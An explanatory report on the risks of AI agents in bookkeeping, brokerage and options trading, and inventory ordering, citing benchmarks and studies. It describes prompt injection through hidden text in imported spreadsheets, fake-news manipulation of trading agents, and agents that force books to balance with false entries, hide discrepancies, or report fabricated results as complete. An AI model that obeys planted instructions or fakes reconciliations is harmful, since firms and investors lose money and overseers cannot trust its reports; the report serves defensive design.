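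In 2025 Penrose Labs, a New York company, tested AI models on this work using a year of financial data from a real software business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that after one month the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of those calculated by human accountants. The results got worse over the following months. Penrose has a commercial interest in automated accounting, and a company that sells a specialised product can benefit when general-purpose models do badly on a test. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

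Even if an agent's first month is nearly correct, small errors can add up over the year. If an agent misstates a $1 million balance by $10,000 every month in the same direction, it will be $120,000 out by December. If the errors were equally large but random in direction, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about $35,000. An agent that misreads a rule makes errors in the same direction, because it applies the same wrong rule each month. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect within single problems, where early mistakes compounded over longer chains of calculation.

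A reconciliation should catch errors, but an agent can force one to balance with a false entry. Suppose the ledger shows $100,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $98,400. A careful bookkeeper would report an unexplained difference of $1,600. An agent instructed to finish the reconciliation could instead record $1,600 of "miscellaneous expenses", which would make the two figures agree. If the real cause was a customer's payment that never arrived, nobody will chase it. The software won't flag the entry, because its debits and credits are equal.

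The newer *APEX-Accounting* test (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks from ten fictional companies. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a related fault, in which a model might correctly identify a discrepancy but then omit it from the final accounting entry or contradict it. This is not necessarily an attempt to force the books to balance, but they end up just as wrong, and the discrepancy is hidden. In MBABench, Grok 4.20 went further on one hard task, adding no formulas and then reporting a complete 30-year model with made-up answers.

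The best model in APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average, but no model passed tasks reliably. The researchers ran each of the 160 tasks eight times, and no model passed more than 2.6 percent of them, about four tasks, in all eight runs. The highest share any model passed at least once was 21.5 percent.

Those pass rates are low partly because each task has about 14 criteria. Small error rates add up across the criteria, as they do across the formulas in a spreadsheet. A model that met each criterion 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 14 in about half its attempts.

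Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software, so this test also has commercial backing. It covers each fictional company only at the end of one month, so unlike Penrose's experiment, it can't show how errors build up over a year. Mercor (2026) notes that the test also leaves out tax, audit and how agents respond when they need clarification. The last omission is important because asking a question would prevent some of the misread instructions.

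### Instructions hidden in an imported sheet

Firms routinely import sheets from suppliers, customers and banks. An agent may treat a sentence in an imported price list as an instruction, where a person would see only text. An attacker could place an instruction in a hidden column, a comment or white text on a white background, telling the agent to alter a payment detail or copy confidential figures elsewhere. An add-in with access to the whole workbook could then change sheets unrelated to the import. If the agent can also read e-mail or place trades, the damage could spread beyond the workbook.

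A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore any instructions it finds in attached files. Yen and colleagues did this when they had a model sort their tasks by type, telling it to treat the files as data only. The precaution is easy to add, but it relies on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead, so it can't guarantee that the model will ignore the instructions.

Some products also ask the user first. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, pauses for confirmation before actions with serious consequences, according to Yen and colleagues. This helps more when the message states what will change and where the instruction came from. A user has no reason to refuse "Update supplier details?" but probably would have one if the message were "Change the bank account for Smith Ltd, as instructed in hidden column K".

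A more dependable defense is to remove the hidden text before the agent reads it. Software can copy only the expected columns into a clean sheet and reject any text in a column that should contain numbers. That check doesn't work for columns that need text, such as product descriptions, so the agent's permissions still have to limit what a hidden instruction could do.

### Copies, comparisons and independent calculations

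The simplest safeguard is to let the agent work on a copy. ChatGPT Pro often overwrote the assumptions sheets it received, and the Claude website sometimes rebuilt a whole template when it only had to fill in a few blanks. If the original is intact, a firm can undo such changes and keep a record of both versions, but it still needs another way to check whether the agent's version is right.

The reviewer needs a list of changes that compares formulas as well as displayed values. When an agent replaces a formula with its current result, the number on the screen stays the same, so comparing values would miss the change. The list also has to be short. One correct Claude Cowork workbook spread its logic over roughly 150,000 cells, and a list of that length would get no more attention than the 711 warnings at Citigroup. Software could group the changes and put the riskiest first, with a line such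 as "Revenue, D5 to D64: 60 formulas replaced by numbers". A list of changes suits edits to an existing workbook. In a newly built one, every cell is a change, so the reviewer learns more by testing it with altered inputs.

Recalculating the file in Excel catches another group of faults. Some agents check their work in LibreOffice, a free alternative that does not always behave like Excel. On a task with deliberate circular formulas, where interest depends on debt and debt depends on interest, the Claude website's LibreOffice calculation produced 1,044 errors in 1,782 formulas. Recalculation takes little effort and is worth doing every time, but it tests only whether the formulas run. The API system that Yen and colleagues built left no formula errors in more than 1,850 attempts, yet its agents still gave wrong answers.

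Catching wrong logic requires an independent calculation, as it did at JPMorgan. AI models often make the same mistakes, so a second model that agrees with the first can make a wrong answer look confirmed. On one of the easiest MBABench tasks, four models in the API system missed the same adjustment and reported cash of $1,275 instead of $1,375. On the ten-year daily accounts in MBABench-2.0, seven agents gave a balance of $933.6 million when the question asked for a movement of $26.4 million.

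Reviewers can't rebuild every workbook, but they can calculate two or three key figures by hand from the original request. They could also have the agent write down how it interprets the request before it starts. A misreading such as "salaries: full monthly amount, paid twice a month" is easy to correct at that stage. Neither version of MBABench tested this step, though it addresses the most common cause of wrong answers.

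### Write access and approval

An agent that only has to produce a forecast doesn't need permission to change last year's accounts. A firm can give it read-only copies of the source data and one folder to write in. The firm should also prevent the agent from editing the check sheet, because it could change the checks to make them pass without fixing the errors.

Locking cells in Excel does not reliably stop an agent from changing them, because many agents use programs that edit the file directly and can ignore the lock. The system that stores the files has to enforce the restriction. Both MBABench teams ran their coding agents in an isolated environment with a firewall that allowed connections only to the AI supplier. The first team did this to stop agents from looking up solutions online, but the firewall would also make it much harder for a manipulated agent to send a firm's figures elsewhere.

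Approval matters most when a workbook affects something outside itself, such as a ledger entry or a payment. The agent can prepare the entries, but a person should post them, for the same reason that firms divide purchasing duties among employees. The approver needs the invoice or bank line behind each entry. Any entry that exists only to remove a difference should need separate approval, whatever its size, because a small net difference may hide two large errors that nearly cancel.

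A confirmation button alone is a weak form of approval, as the two clicks at Citigroup showed. A firm could instead have the agent submit its unexplained differences along with the entries, and have the accounting system check that those differences add up to the gap between the ledger and the bank statement. In the earlier example, the system would compare the statement with the ledger from before the agent's adjustments, find a $1,600 gap, and block every entry until the listed differences added up to that amount.

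## AI agents connected to brokerage accounts

An AI agent connected to a brokerage account can buy and sell without a person checking its orders first, whereas a person can still check the accounting entries an agent prepares before posting them. Brokers began offering such connections to private investors on a large scale only in 2026, so most of what researchers know about the risks comes from documentation, reviews of software designs and simulations.

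### From a sentence to an order

Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened accounts to AI agents in May 2026. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes a trial version limited to shares. Customers connected an agent such as Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. Robinhood later added options trading. In late September it launched built-in agents for customers without technical skills, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Customers choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and can type an order such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or set up a "Loop", a task the agent repeats, even overnight.

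Customers had already opened more than 150,000 agent accounts through the technical version, and Robinhood said the agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is about 200 per account each day, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades.

Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents. Interactive Brokers introduced a link to Claude that requires the customer to review every order, according to The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*.

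If a customer asks Claude to buy $200 of Ford shares, the model picks the order tool from a list that the broker supplies and fills in the stock and the amount. The broker's MCP server passes this request to the broker's order system, which routes it to a trading venue like any other customer's order. The server then returns the result to the model as text. An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools, including one that simulates an order and shows warnings and another that places the order.

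The first step, interpreting the customer's instruction, is the hardest to check because the instruction may have more than one meaning. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests asking an agent to buy $100 of a fictional stock, ROAR, whenever its price falls by at least 2 percent in a day. If ROAR drops 3 percent at the opening and stays there, an agent that keeps track of its purchases spends $100. An agent that checks the price every 15 minutes and treats each check as a new event buys 26 times during the trading day and spends $2,600.

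Robinhood lets customers limit how much the agent trades at a time, but each of these orders is for only $100. The danger is repeated orders, as it was with Knight's router, which had no check comparing the orders it sent with those it received. A daily limit of $300 would stop the agent after three purchases.

### Whose money is at risk

Robinhood's agents can place trades only in a dedicated account. If a customer puts $1,000 into it and the agent can only buy shares outright, the customer can lose at most $1,000. This limit is a strong protection because it applies whatever the cause of the error. The dedicated account protects privacy less, since an agent connected through MCP can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

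The customer bears any loss inside the account. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* compares the terms at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, all of which put the risk of an investment decision on the customer. SIPC, the US scheme that protects brokerage customers, replaces missing assets when a broker fails, up to $500,000 per customer, but doesn't cover a bad trade at a solvent broker.

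Roberts reported that Robinhood compares its agents' suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend. The law on liability is still unclear, but the comparison seems weak for the built-in agents because Robinhood selects the models and gives them the means to trade. Matt Chancey, a financial adviser quoted by The Daily Upside, pointed out that Robinhood makes money when it executes trades. It therefore has a commercial reason to make approval optional.

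Robinhood (2026) promised in its launch announcement that customers could disable their agents instantly, but it warns in its risk disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both can be true, since disconnecting an agent may take seconds once the customer notices a problem. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade, but a customer who runs a Loop overnight will probably be asleep when the notification arrives.

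Press coverage of Robinhood's agents does not appear to document any case of a customer losing money through an agent's error. This is only mildly reassuring, because the products are months old and a broker can settle a complaint privately.

Outside the brokerage system, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde made a large mistake on 22 February 2026. It tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had set it up days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Boston 25 News. A $100 limit on each transfer, enforced by the software that sent the money, would have prevented the loss whether or not the bot understood its error.

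### Scoring 26 options agents

Options carry more risk than shares bought outright, because a small change in an order can greatly increase the possible loss. An option gives its buyer the right to buy shares (a call) or sell them (a put) at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A standard US contract covers 100 shares. The seller receives a payment, called the premium, and has to trade if the buyer uses the right. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares may have to buy them at the market price, however high, to deliver them, so the possible loss has no upper limit.

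*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, an October 2026 paper by Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University, examines AI agents that trade options. Wang and Saxena screened 765 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 215 that qualified. Among other criteria, a language model had to make, propose or vet an options decision. The field is very young, with 129 of the 215 projects created in the two weeks around a single programming competition. 161 of them had no "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

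Wang and Saxena then scored 26 systems in detail. Of the systems they found, they included every broker interface, every academic system and every open-source project with at least 20 stars. They added nine less popular projects to cover a wider range of designs.

The score covers 18 safeguards. Seven concern ordinary mistakes and market stress, such as calculating the maximum loss before a trade. The other 11 concern security, such as verifying where a news item came from. A system gets full credit for a safeguard only if code, settings or the platform's rules enforce it outside the language model. It gets partial credit if the safeguard is optional, if it depends on the model following an instruction, or if the agent can clear it. The researchers separately recorded whether a person had to approve orders and the worst loss an order could cause.

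| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without a mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

None of the 26 fully authenticated the text they read or cross-checked market data against an independent source.

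The total of 10 out of 22 systems with a pre-trade limit overstates how common such limits are among the products people use. Six of the 10 come from the nine projects that the researchers picked for variety. Without that group, only 4 of the 15 systems that can place orders have such a limit.

These scores are based on documented designs, not observed losses. A safeguard that a broker uses but doesn't document counts as absent, and one that a customer has switched off counts as present. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss from an autonomous options agent. One person scored the first systems, and an AI model helped to score the 13 added later. The study didn't measure how closely two human scorers would agree, and it leaves out trading firms' private systems.

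"Can reach unbounded loss" describes an order's worst possible outcome, usually in an account already approved to sell uncovered options, and does not apply to every customer. Alpaca, for example, rejects uncovered options for everyone, so an agent there can submit an option order without confirmation but cannot take on an unlimited loss. The same open-source agent could take on such a loss at a broker with looser rules.

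A broker's documents can leave the worst case unclear. According to one Robinhood page, agents can only buy options, but the description of its order tool also allows some kinds of selling. An agent that can only buy options can lose the premium it pays, while one that can also sell them could end up having to buy shares that are falling in price.

### One missing put

A common options trade shows how a loss can grow without any obvious change in the order. Suppose an agent expects a share not to fall below $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, and receives $1 a share overall, or $100 for one contract on each side. The sold put may oblige the account to buy 100 shares at $100 each, but the bought put lets it sell them at $95. If *S* is the share price on the day the options expire, the loss in dollars is

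$$L(S) = 100\,[\max(100-S,\,0) - \max(95-S,\,0) - 1]$$

Without the bought put, the middle term disappears. Wang and Saxena keep the $1 payment the same in both cases, which gives these results:

| Share price at expiry | Both puts | Sold put only |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | Gain $100 | Gain $100 |
| $97 | Lose $200 | Lose $200 |
| $90 | Lose $400 | Lose $900 |
| $80 | Lose $400 | Lose $1,900 |
| $0 | Lose $400 | Lose $9,900 |

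The two positions give the same result as long as the share stays at $95 or above, except that the sold put alone would bring in more than $1 a share because the agent would not pay for the protective put. An agent that compares past returns could therefore conclude from accurate figures that the protection is a waste of money.

This also makes manipulated input hard to detect. Someone can mislead an agent with the true statement that this kind of protection rarely pays out. A filter that looks for fabricated news or hidden commands would not flag this. Checking the resulting order works better, because its worst outcome can be calculated.

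A size limit doesn't distinguish between the two positions. Each contains one sold contract on the same share, so a limit of five contracts accepts both. A spending cap also accepts both, since each brings money in. A limit on the total strike value of the options in an order would count the protected position as larger, at $19,500 against $10,000, because it contains two puts. Four of the 13 systems that could reach unbounded loss had a size limit.

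If a customer sets a maximum-loss limit of $1,000, the broker accepts a position that risks $400 and rejects one that risks $9,900. It also rejects any position with unlimited potential loss. Only 4 of the 22 systems that could place orders calculated and enforced such a limit before a trade.

The calculation has to cover the whole account as it would look after the order. Otherwise an agent could open the protected position, then sell the $95 put a day later. Selling an option one already owns looks harmless, but here it would leave the other put unprotected. For a limit *B*, the rule is

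$$\max_{S \ge 0} L_{\text{after}}(S) \le B$$

where *L*~after~ is the loss on everything the account would then hold. This version covers options on one share. An account with several shares needs the same calculation for each, and the broker has to add up the results.

The protection can also fail if the sold put fills but the bought put never does. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the worst loss for each option separately as well as for the whole order. Applied strictly, their rule would reject the protected position too, because its sold put alone risks $9,900. Sending both puts as a single combined order, as one of the 26 systems did, prevents the sold put from filling alone.

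Maximum loss is a crude measure because it ignores how likely the loss is. The unprotected put loses $9,900 only if the share becomes worthless, and a customer who buys 100 shares at $99 risks the same amount. A $1,000 limit would block that ordinary purchase, so shares probably need a separate limit. The rule also doesn't prevent a series of small losses. An agent that lost $400 a week would lose $20,800 in a year without breaking a $1,000 limit on open positions, so the customer also needs a cap on total losses.

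Human traders have ruined clients by selling options without protection. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold natural-gas options this way. When the price of gas jumped 18 percent in 2018, about 290 clients learned they had lost everything in their accounts and might also owe the broker money.

### Confirmation by the same agent

The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before its MCP server accepts an order. The server checks the proposed order and returns a code, which the agent must submit within 60 seconds to place the trade. This ensures that the order placed matches the one tested, which may catch accidental changes.

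But the agent that requests the code can also use it. If the agent has wrongly dropped the $95 put, it leaves the put out of both steps, so the two orders match and the trade goes ahead. The Citigroup trader made a similar comparison when the screen showed the typed number with a minus sign. Seven of the 26 systems had an approval step that was off by default, that a documented setting could remove, or that the agent could clear by itself.

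An independent confirmation would reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's phone app. It would show the order and a maximum loss calculated by the broker. It would apply only to that exact order, so any later change by the agent would invalidate it.

Even a human approver may not notice the missing put. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but Wang and Saxena still rated both as allowing unbounded losses, because a customer with permission to sell uncovered calls can approve one. The screen would show an ordinary order that brings in a premium. The customer would have a better chance of noticing the problem if the screen also showed "maximum loss: $9,900".

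Other option statistics are even harder to judge. Implied volatility, for example, is the size of the future swings in a share's price that an option's market price assumes. Traders calculate it with a pricing model and can't read it off a chart of the share. If an agent claims that a share's implied volatility is higher than on 80 percent of past days, the customer needs historical data and a calculation to verify the claim.

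A mistake about volatility can lose money even if the share moves in the right direction. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent buys a 30-day call just before a company announcement, when implied volatility is 80 percent. After the announcement, implied volatility falls to 25 percent, as it normally does once the uncertainty has gone. The share then has to rise more than 8.7 percent for the trade to make money. For a $100 share, the same pricing model puts the call at about $9 before the announcement. If the share rises to $105 the next day, the call is worth about $6. A customer who approved the order because good news seemed likely would lose about a third of the money even though the news was good.

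### Fake news in a simulated account

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, December 2025) tested how trading agents respond to manipulated information. The researchers gave each agent $5,000 in simulated money and replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US shares. Adaptive agents chose their own tools and steps, while procedural agents always went from analysis to decision to order. The researchers altered one part of the system at a time, and in the fake-news test they left share prices unchanged.

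| Agent | Return over the month | Biggest fall from a peak | Most money in one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

Fake news cut the adaptive agent's profit by more than half, from about $580 with genuine news to $263. But genuine news had already led the agent to put 80 percent of its money into one company's shares. A limit of, say, 20 percent per company would have reduced the risk of such a concentrated holding, with or without an attacker.

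Yan and colleagues suggest that the procedural agent's fixed sequence of steps partly protected it from fake news. But that agent also kept only 27 percent of its money invested on average, against 69 percent for the adaptive agent when it was given fake news. An account that holds mostly cash fluctuates less whatever its agent reads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed steps.

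The researchers did much more damage when they falsified the reports an agent received about its own trades and cash. A procedural agent that had gained 0.9 percent with accurate reports lost 61 percent with false ones, and its holdings averaged almost six and a half times its capital. A real broker could prevent most of this by checking each purchase against its own record of the customer's cash, since the false reports would not change that record.

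The simulation covers only one month and leaves out fees and slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price obtained. These omissions matter less for a $5,000 account in heavily traded shares than for a large fund, though costs would add up for an agent that trades often. A larger limitation is that the researchers controlled the information directly, so the results show what happens once false information reaches an agent, but not how often an outsider could get it there.

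### Four hundred agents and one headline

One agent with $5,000 can't move the price of a large company's shares, but thousands of similar agents might. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 review also by Wang and Saxena, examined this possibility along with the designs of 15 academic trading systems.

Two experts rated each of the 15 designs on whether it could foresee a crash, react to it, limit losses and recover. They also rated its protection against false sources, direct attacks on the agent, and a compromised agent harming others. Twelve designs got no credit on at least one of the four crash measures. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none both checked a source's origin and sought confirmation from a second source.

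None of the seven projects that had released their code enforced a stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) or a position limit outside the model, and none contained code to send orders to a broker. They are research prototypes, so the missing limits mainly matter to anyone who copies the design into a live product. The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. When the researchers had an AI model repeat the assessment for comparison, it disagreed with the experts on 53 percent of the individual ratings.

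The second half of the review tested three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Robinhood offers a newer Luna model free until the end of 2026. Each model managed a holding in a single company's stock. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

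The researchers then put hundreds of agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run because they all sold their whole holdings at almost the same time. In a separate test with no fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent. The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a share price moves too far did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the models removed both effects.

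The figure of 400 doesn't apply to real markets, where the effect depends on how much the agents hold compared with everyone else's trading. The crash required agents to hold the same share, read the same headline and sell everything at once, but Robinhood's customers own different shares and give their agents different instructions. Some similarity is still likely if many customers use the same few models and news feeds, but nobody has yet measured it among real agent accounts.

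### Limits the model cannot change

Many agents have their limits written into the prompt, for example "never risk more than $500". This takes little effort and may prevent some accidental mistakes. But the model reads the limit alongside news and other outside text, and may ignore or misinterpret it. One open-source agent, tasty-agent, relies on a written instruction telling the model to ask for confirmation, but its order tool will place a trade after a single request.

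A pre-trade limit in separate software avoids this problem because the software applies the limit regardless of what the agent writes. The software still needs accurate data from the broker, and the agent must not have permission to change the limit.

The most popular projects in Wang and Saxena's options study enforced the fewest safeguards outside the model. Of the 18 safeguards, Lumibot, with 2,086 stars, enforced none, and openalgo, with 2,722, enforced two. No broker interface enforced more than three. The best two systems each enforced eight, but one had no stars and the other had three.

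Brokers can protect far more people than individual programmers can, since one rule covers every agent on the platform. Wang and Saxena propose giving agents their own permission level for options, separate from the customer's. A customer could still sell uncovered calls personally, but the broker would refuse such orders from an agent. This would prevent unbounded losses on six of the eight broker interfaces without any change to the agents. Experienced customers who want their agents to make those trades would have to place them by hand.

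One of the two best-protected systems, alpaca-options-agent, does not let its model create orders. Fixed code selects possible trades and removes those that break the risk rules, and the model can only reject trades from the remaining list. If someone manipulates the model, it might reject good trades or let through a poor one, but it can't add a trade the rules forbid. The system has traded only with simulated money, so it is unclear how much profit a customer would give up for this protection.

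## AI agents that order stock and set prices

A bad stock order can take much longer to notice than a bad share order, which can lose money within seconds. The stock order may look sensible until the goods arrive weeks later, and by then the buyer may have repeated the mistake several times. Most of the evidence on AI agents in this work comes from simulations and a few small shops that AI companies run as experiments. The only case in this section of heavy losses at many ordinary businesses dates from 2014 and involved conventional pricing software.

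### Ordering the same crates three times

Researchers often study ordering mistakes with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s that business schools still use. Four players run a beer supply chain in which the retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Each week, players decide only how much to order from the next stage up. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Players pay to store unsold beer and pay a penalty for orders they can't fill yet. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

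Many players forget about the beer that is already on its way. A buyer can avoid this by looking at the inventory position instead of the shelf:

$$\text{inventory position} = \text{stock on hand} + \text{stock on order} - \text{unfilled orders}$$

Suppose a shop sells 10 crates a week and wants 20 left on the shelf at the end of each week. An order placed at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 4. The shop has been ordering 10 crates a week, but in week 1 a street party doubles its sales.

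Buyer A looks only at the shelf, where she wants to keep 20 crates. She orders 10 crates for normal sales, plus any shortfall from 20 or minus any excess. Buyer B orders enough to bring the inventory position up to 50 crates, which covers three weeks of sales and the reserve of 20.

| Week | Customers buy | A orders | A's shelf | B orders | B's shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
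| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Buyer A finds the shelf 10 crates short three weeks in a row and orders 10 more each time, while Buyer B orders the missing crates only once. When all of Buyer A's crates arrive, she has twice the stock she wanted, so she stops ordering for four weeks, and by week 11 the shelf is empty.

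The wholesaler sees only the orders. Buyer A's range from 0 to 30 crates, although customers bought 10 in every week but one. If the wholesaler makes the same mistake, the distributor's orders will swing even more. This growth in the swings is the bullwhip effect. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a set of tests for AI agents that manage stock, measure it by comparing the standard deviation of demand at two neighbouring stages:

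$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{upstream}}}{\sigma_{\text{downstream}}}$$

Over these 12 weeks, β is 4 for buyer A and 1 for buyer B, so A makes the swings four times as large and B passes them on unchanged.

### Cheaper than students on average

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in 12 classes.

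Older models had roughly twice the costs of the student teams. Two of the models tested, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models did much better. With no special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 percent lower than the student teams', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77 percent lower. The best combination of model, spending cap and shared information cut costs by 80 percent.

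The researchers cite earlier work in which experienced managers got results similar to the students' in the game, so using students may not have made the comparison easier. A fixed rule like buyer B's would be a tougher comparison, and it costs almost nothing to run.

The individual runs look less impressive than the averages:

| Model, without special help | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
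|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The last column gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The reported savings imply that the average student team's costs were between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost at least a quarter more than the average student team's, even though the model's costs were a third lower overall.

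A firm has to pay for the warehouse space and unsold beer from the single run it gets, not from the average of 30. If a result as bad as the worst occurs once in 30 runs, a wholesaler with 20 independent supply chains has about an even chance of seeing at least one within 25 weeks.

### Different orders for identical demand

Customers bought exactly the same amounts in every run, so the differences came from the agents. Long and colleagues split the variance of an order, *q*, into two parts, where *D* is the pattern of customer demand:

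$$\operatorname{Var}(q) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(q \mid D)\big]$$

Part of the variance in orders comes from changes in demand. The rest remains even when demand is fixed, because the same agent can order different amounts in the same situation. In one test, the researchers kept demand at four cases a week, which eliminated the first source of variance. Orders still varied a good deal from run to run.

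In both tests the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the differences grew at each stage up the chain and over the weeks. The researchers call this the "agent bullwhip". If the retailer orders nine cases in one run and 11 in another, the wholesaler has different stock in each run and faces a different decision the next week. The agents did not become more consistent with experience, even though they received feedback on their costs.

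Asking the model 10 or even 100 times per order and taking the most common answer left the runs varying about as much as before. The researchers blame systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or forgetting goods in transit. Buyer A, for example, would still reorder the missing crates, because all 100 answers would contain the same mistake.

This doesn't fully explain the variation, because a consistent error should produce consistent orders. Perhaps the answers were spread over so many quantities that the winning quantity kept changing, and the supply chain then amplified the remaining small differences. The spread could serve as a warning. If ten answers to the same question range from 8 to 60 cases, a person should check the order before it goes out.

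### A spending cap and more training

Two measures made Qwen-3 4B much steadier:

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special help | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Training on the whole chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap limited each agent's spending over the whole game to twice total customer demand. It works mainly by preventing panic orders after a shortage. Long and colleagues report a 22 percent saving from the cap in one part of the paper and only 3 percent in another, so the effect on the average is uncertain. The table uses the 22 percent figure. The saving was 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

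The researchers set the cap knowing total demand, which a real buyer doesn't know. A cap on total spending also doesn't stop an agent from placing one enormous order in the first week.

The researchers trained the model on simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs than in other games. One shared model learned from all four positions in the chain, then played each position separately with only local information. Orders were apparently still not entirely steady after this training, since the researchers say only that the largest weekly order stayed below 100 cases, while customers never wanted more than eight.

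When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the result was worse than with no training. This is a problem for real supply chains, where the retailer, the wholesaler and the factory are usually different companies that don't share their costs. A single company can, however, set a spending cap on its own.

Better instructions helped weaker models but made almost no difference to more advanced ones. Telling GPT-4o mini to minimise a weighted average of storage and shortage costs, instead of "total costs", cut its costs by 44 percent.

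The evidence on sharing information is mixed. Showing every agent the current week's customer demand reduced costs for all the models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the advanced models did worse than they had with current demand alone. Data on inventory position or goods in transit helped little and often increased the bullwhip effect, which is surprising given how much it helped buyer B.

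Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, got a different result. They ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek and GPT models, 32 times for 20 periods in each set-up. Telling the agents about stock and unfilled orders at the other stages reduced the variance of orders in all four single-type teams. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, and Jiang and colleagues measured swings in orders while the other team reported mainly costs. A firm should therefore test data sharing with its own model before relying on it.

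### Anchoring and chasing yesterday's sales

Zhao and colleagues tested five language models for ordering habits that psychologists have found in people. One test uses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once for a single day and throws away whatever is left. The best order depends on the cost of running out, *c~u~*, and the cost of having one item too many, *c~o~*:

$$\text{critical ratio} = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

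A café that buys cakes for $2 and sells them for $8 loses $6 in profit for each cake it runs short and $2 for each cake left over. The ratio is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, so the café should order enough to meet demand on 75 percent of days. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cakes, that means ordering 75.

People tend to start from average demand, here 50, and adjust too little. The researchers measure this anchoring with

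$$q = \mu + \alpha'(q^* - \mu)$$

where *μ* is average demand, *q\** is the best order and *α′* is the share of the necessary adjustment that the buyer makes. A buyer with an *α′* of 0.4 orders 60 cakes. This costs surprisingly little, because expected profit falls only from $225 a day to $216.

Chasing demand, a separate habit, means raising today's order because yesterday was busy. The researchers detect it by correlating each order with the previous day's demand, which should give zero if demand is independent from day to day. In a supply chain, chasing can do more harm than anchoring because it passes random jumps in demand on to the supplier.

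Most of the models showed significant biases. GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 largely avoided them in the newsvendor test but had disappointing results in the Beer Game. Describing the same choice as a loss instead of a profit did not make the models more willing to take risks, although research on people suggests it might. The remedies the researchers explored for anchoring included prompting the models to reflect on their decisions.

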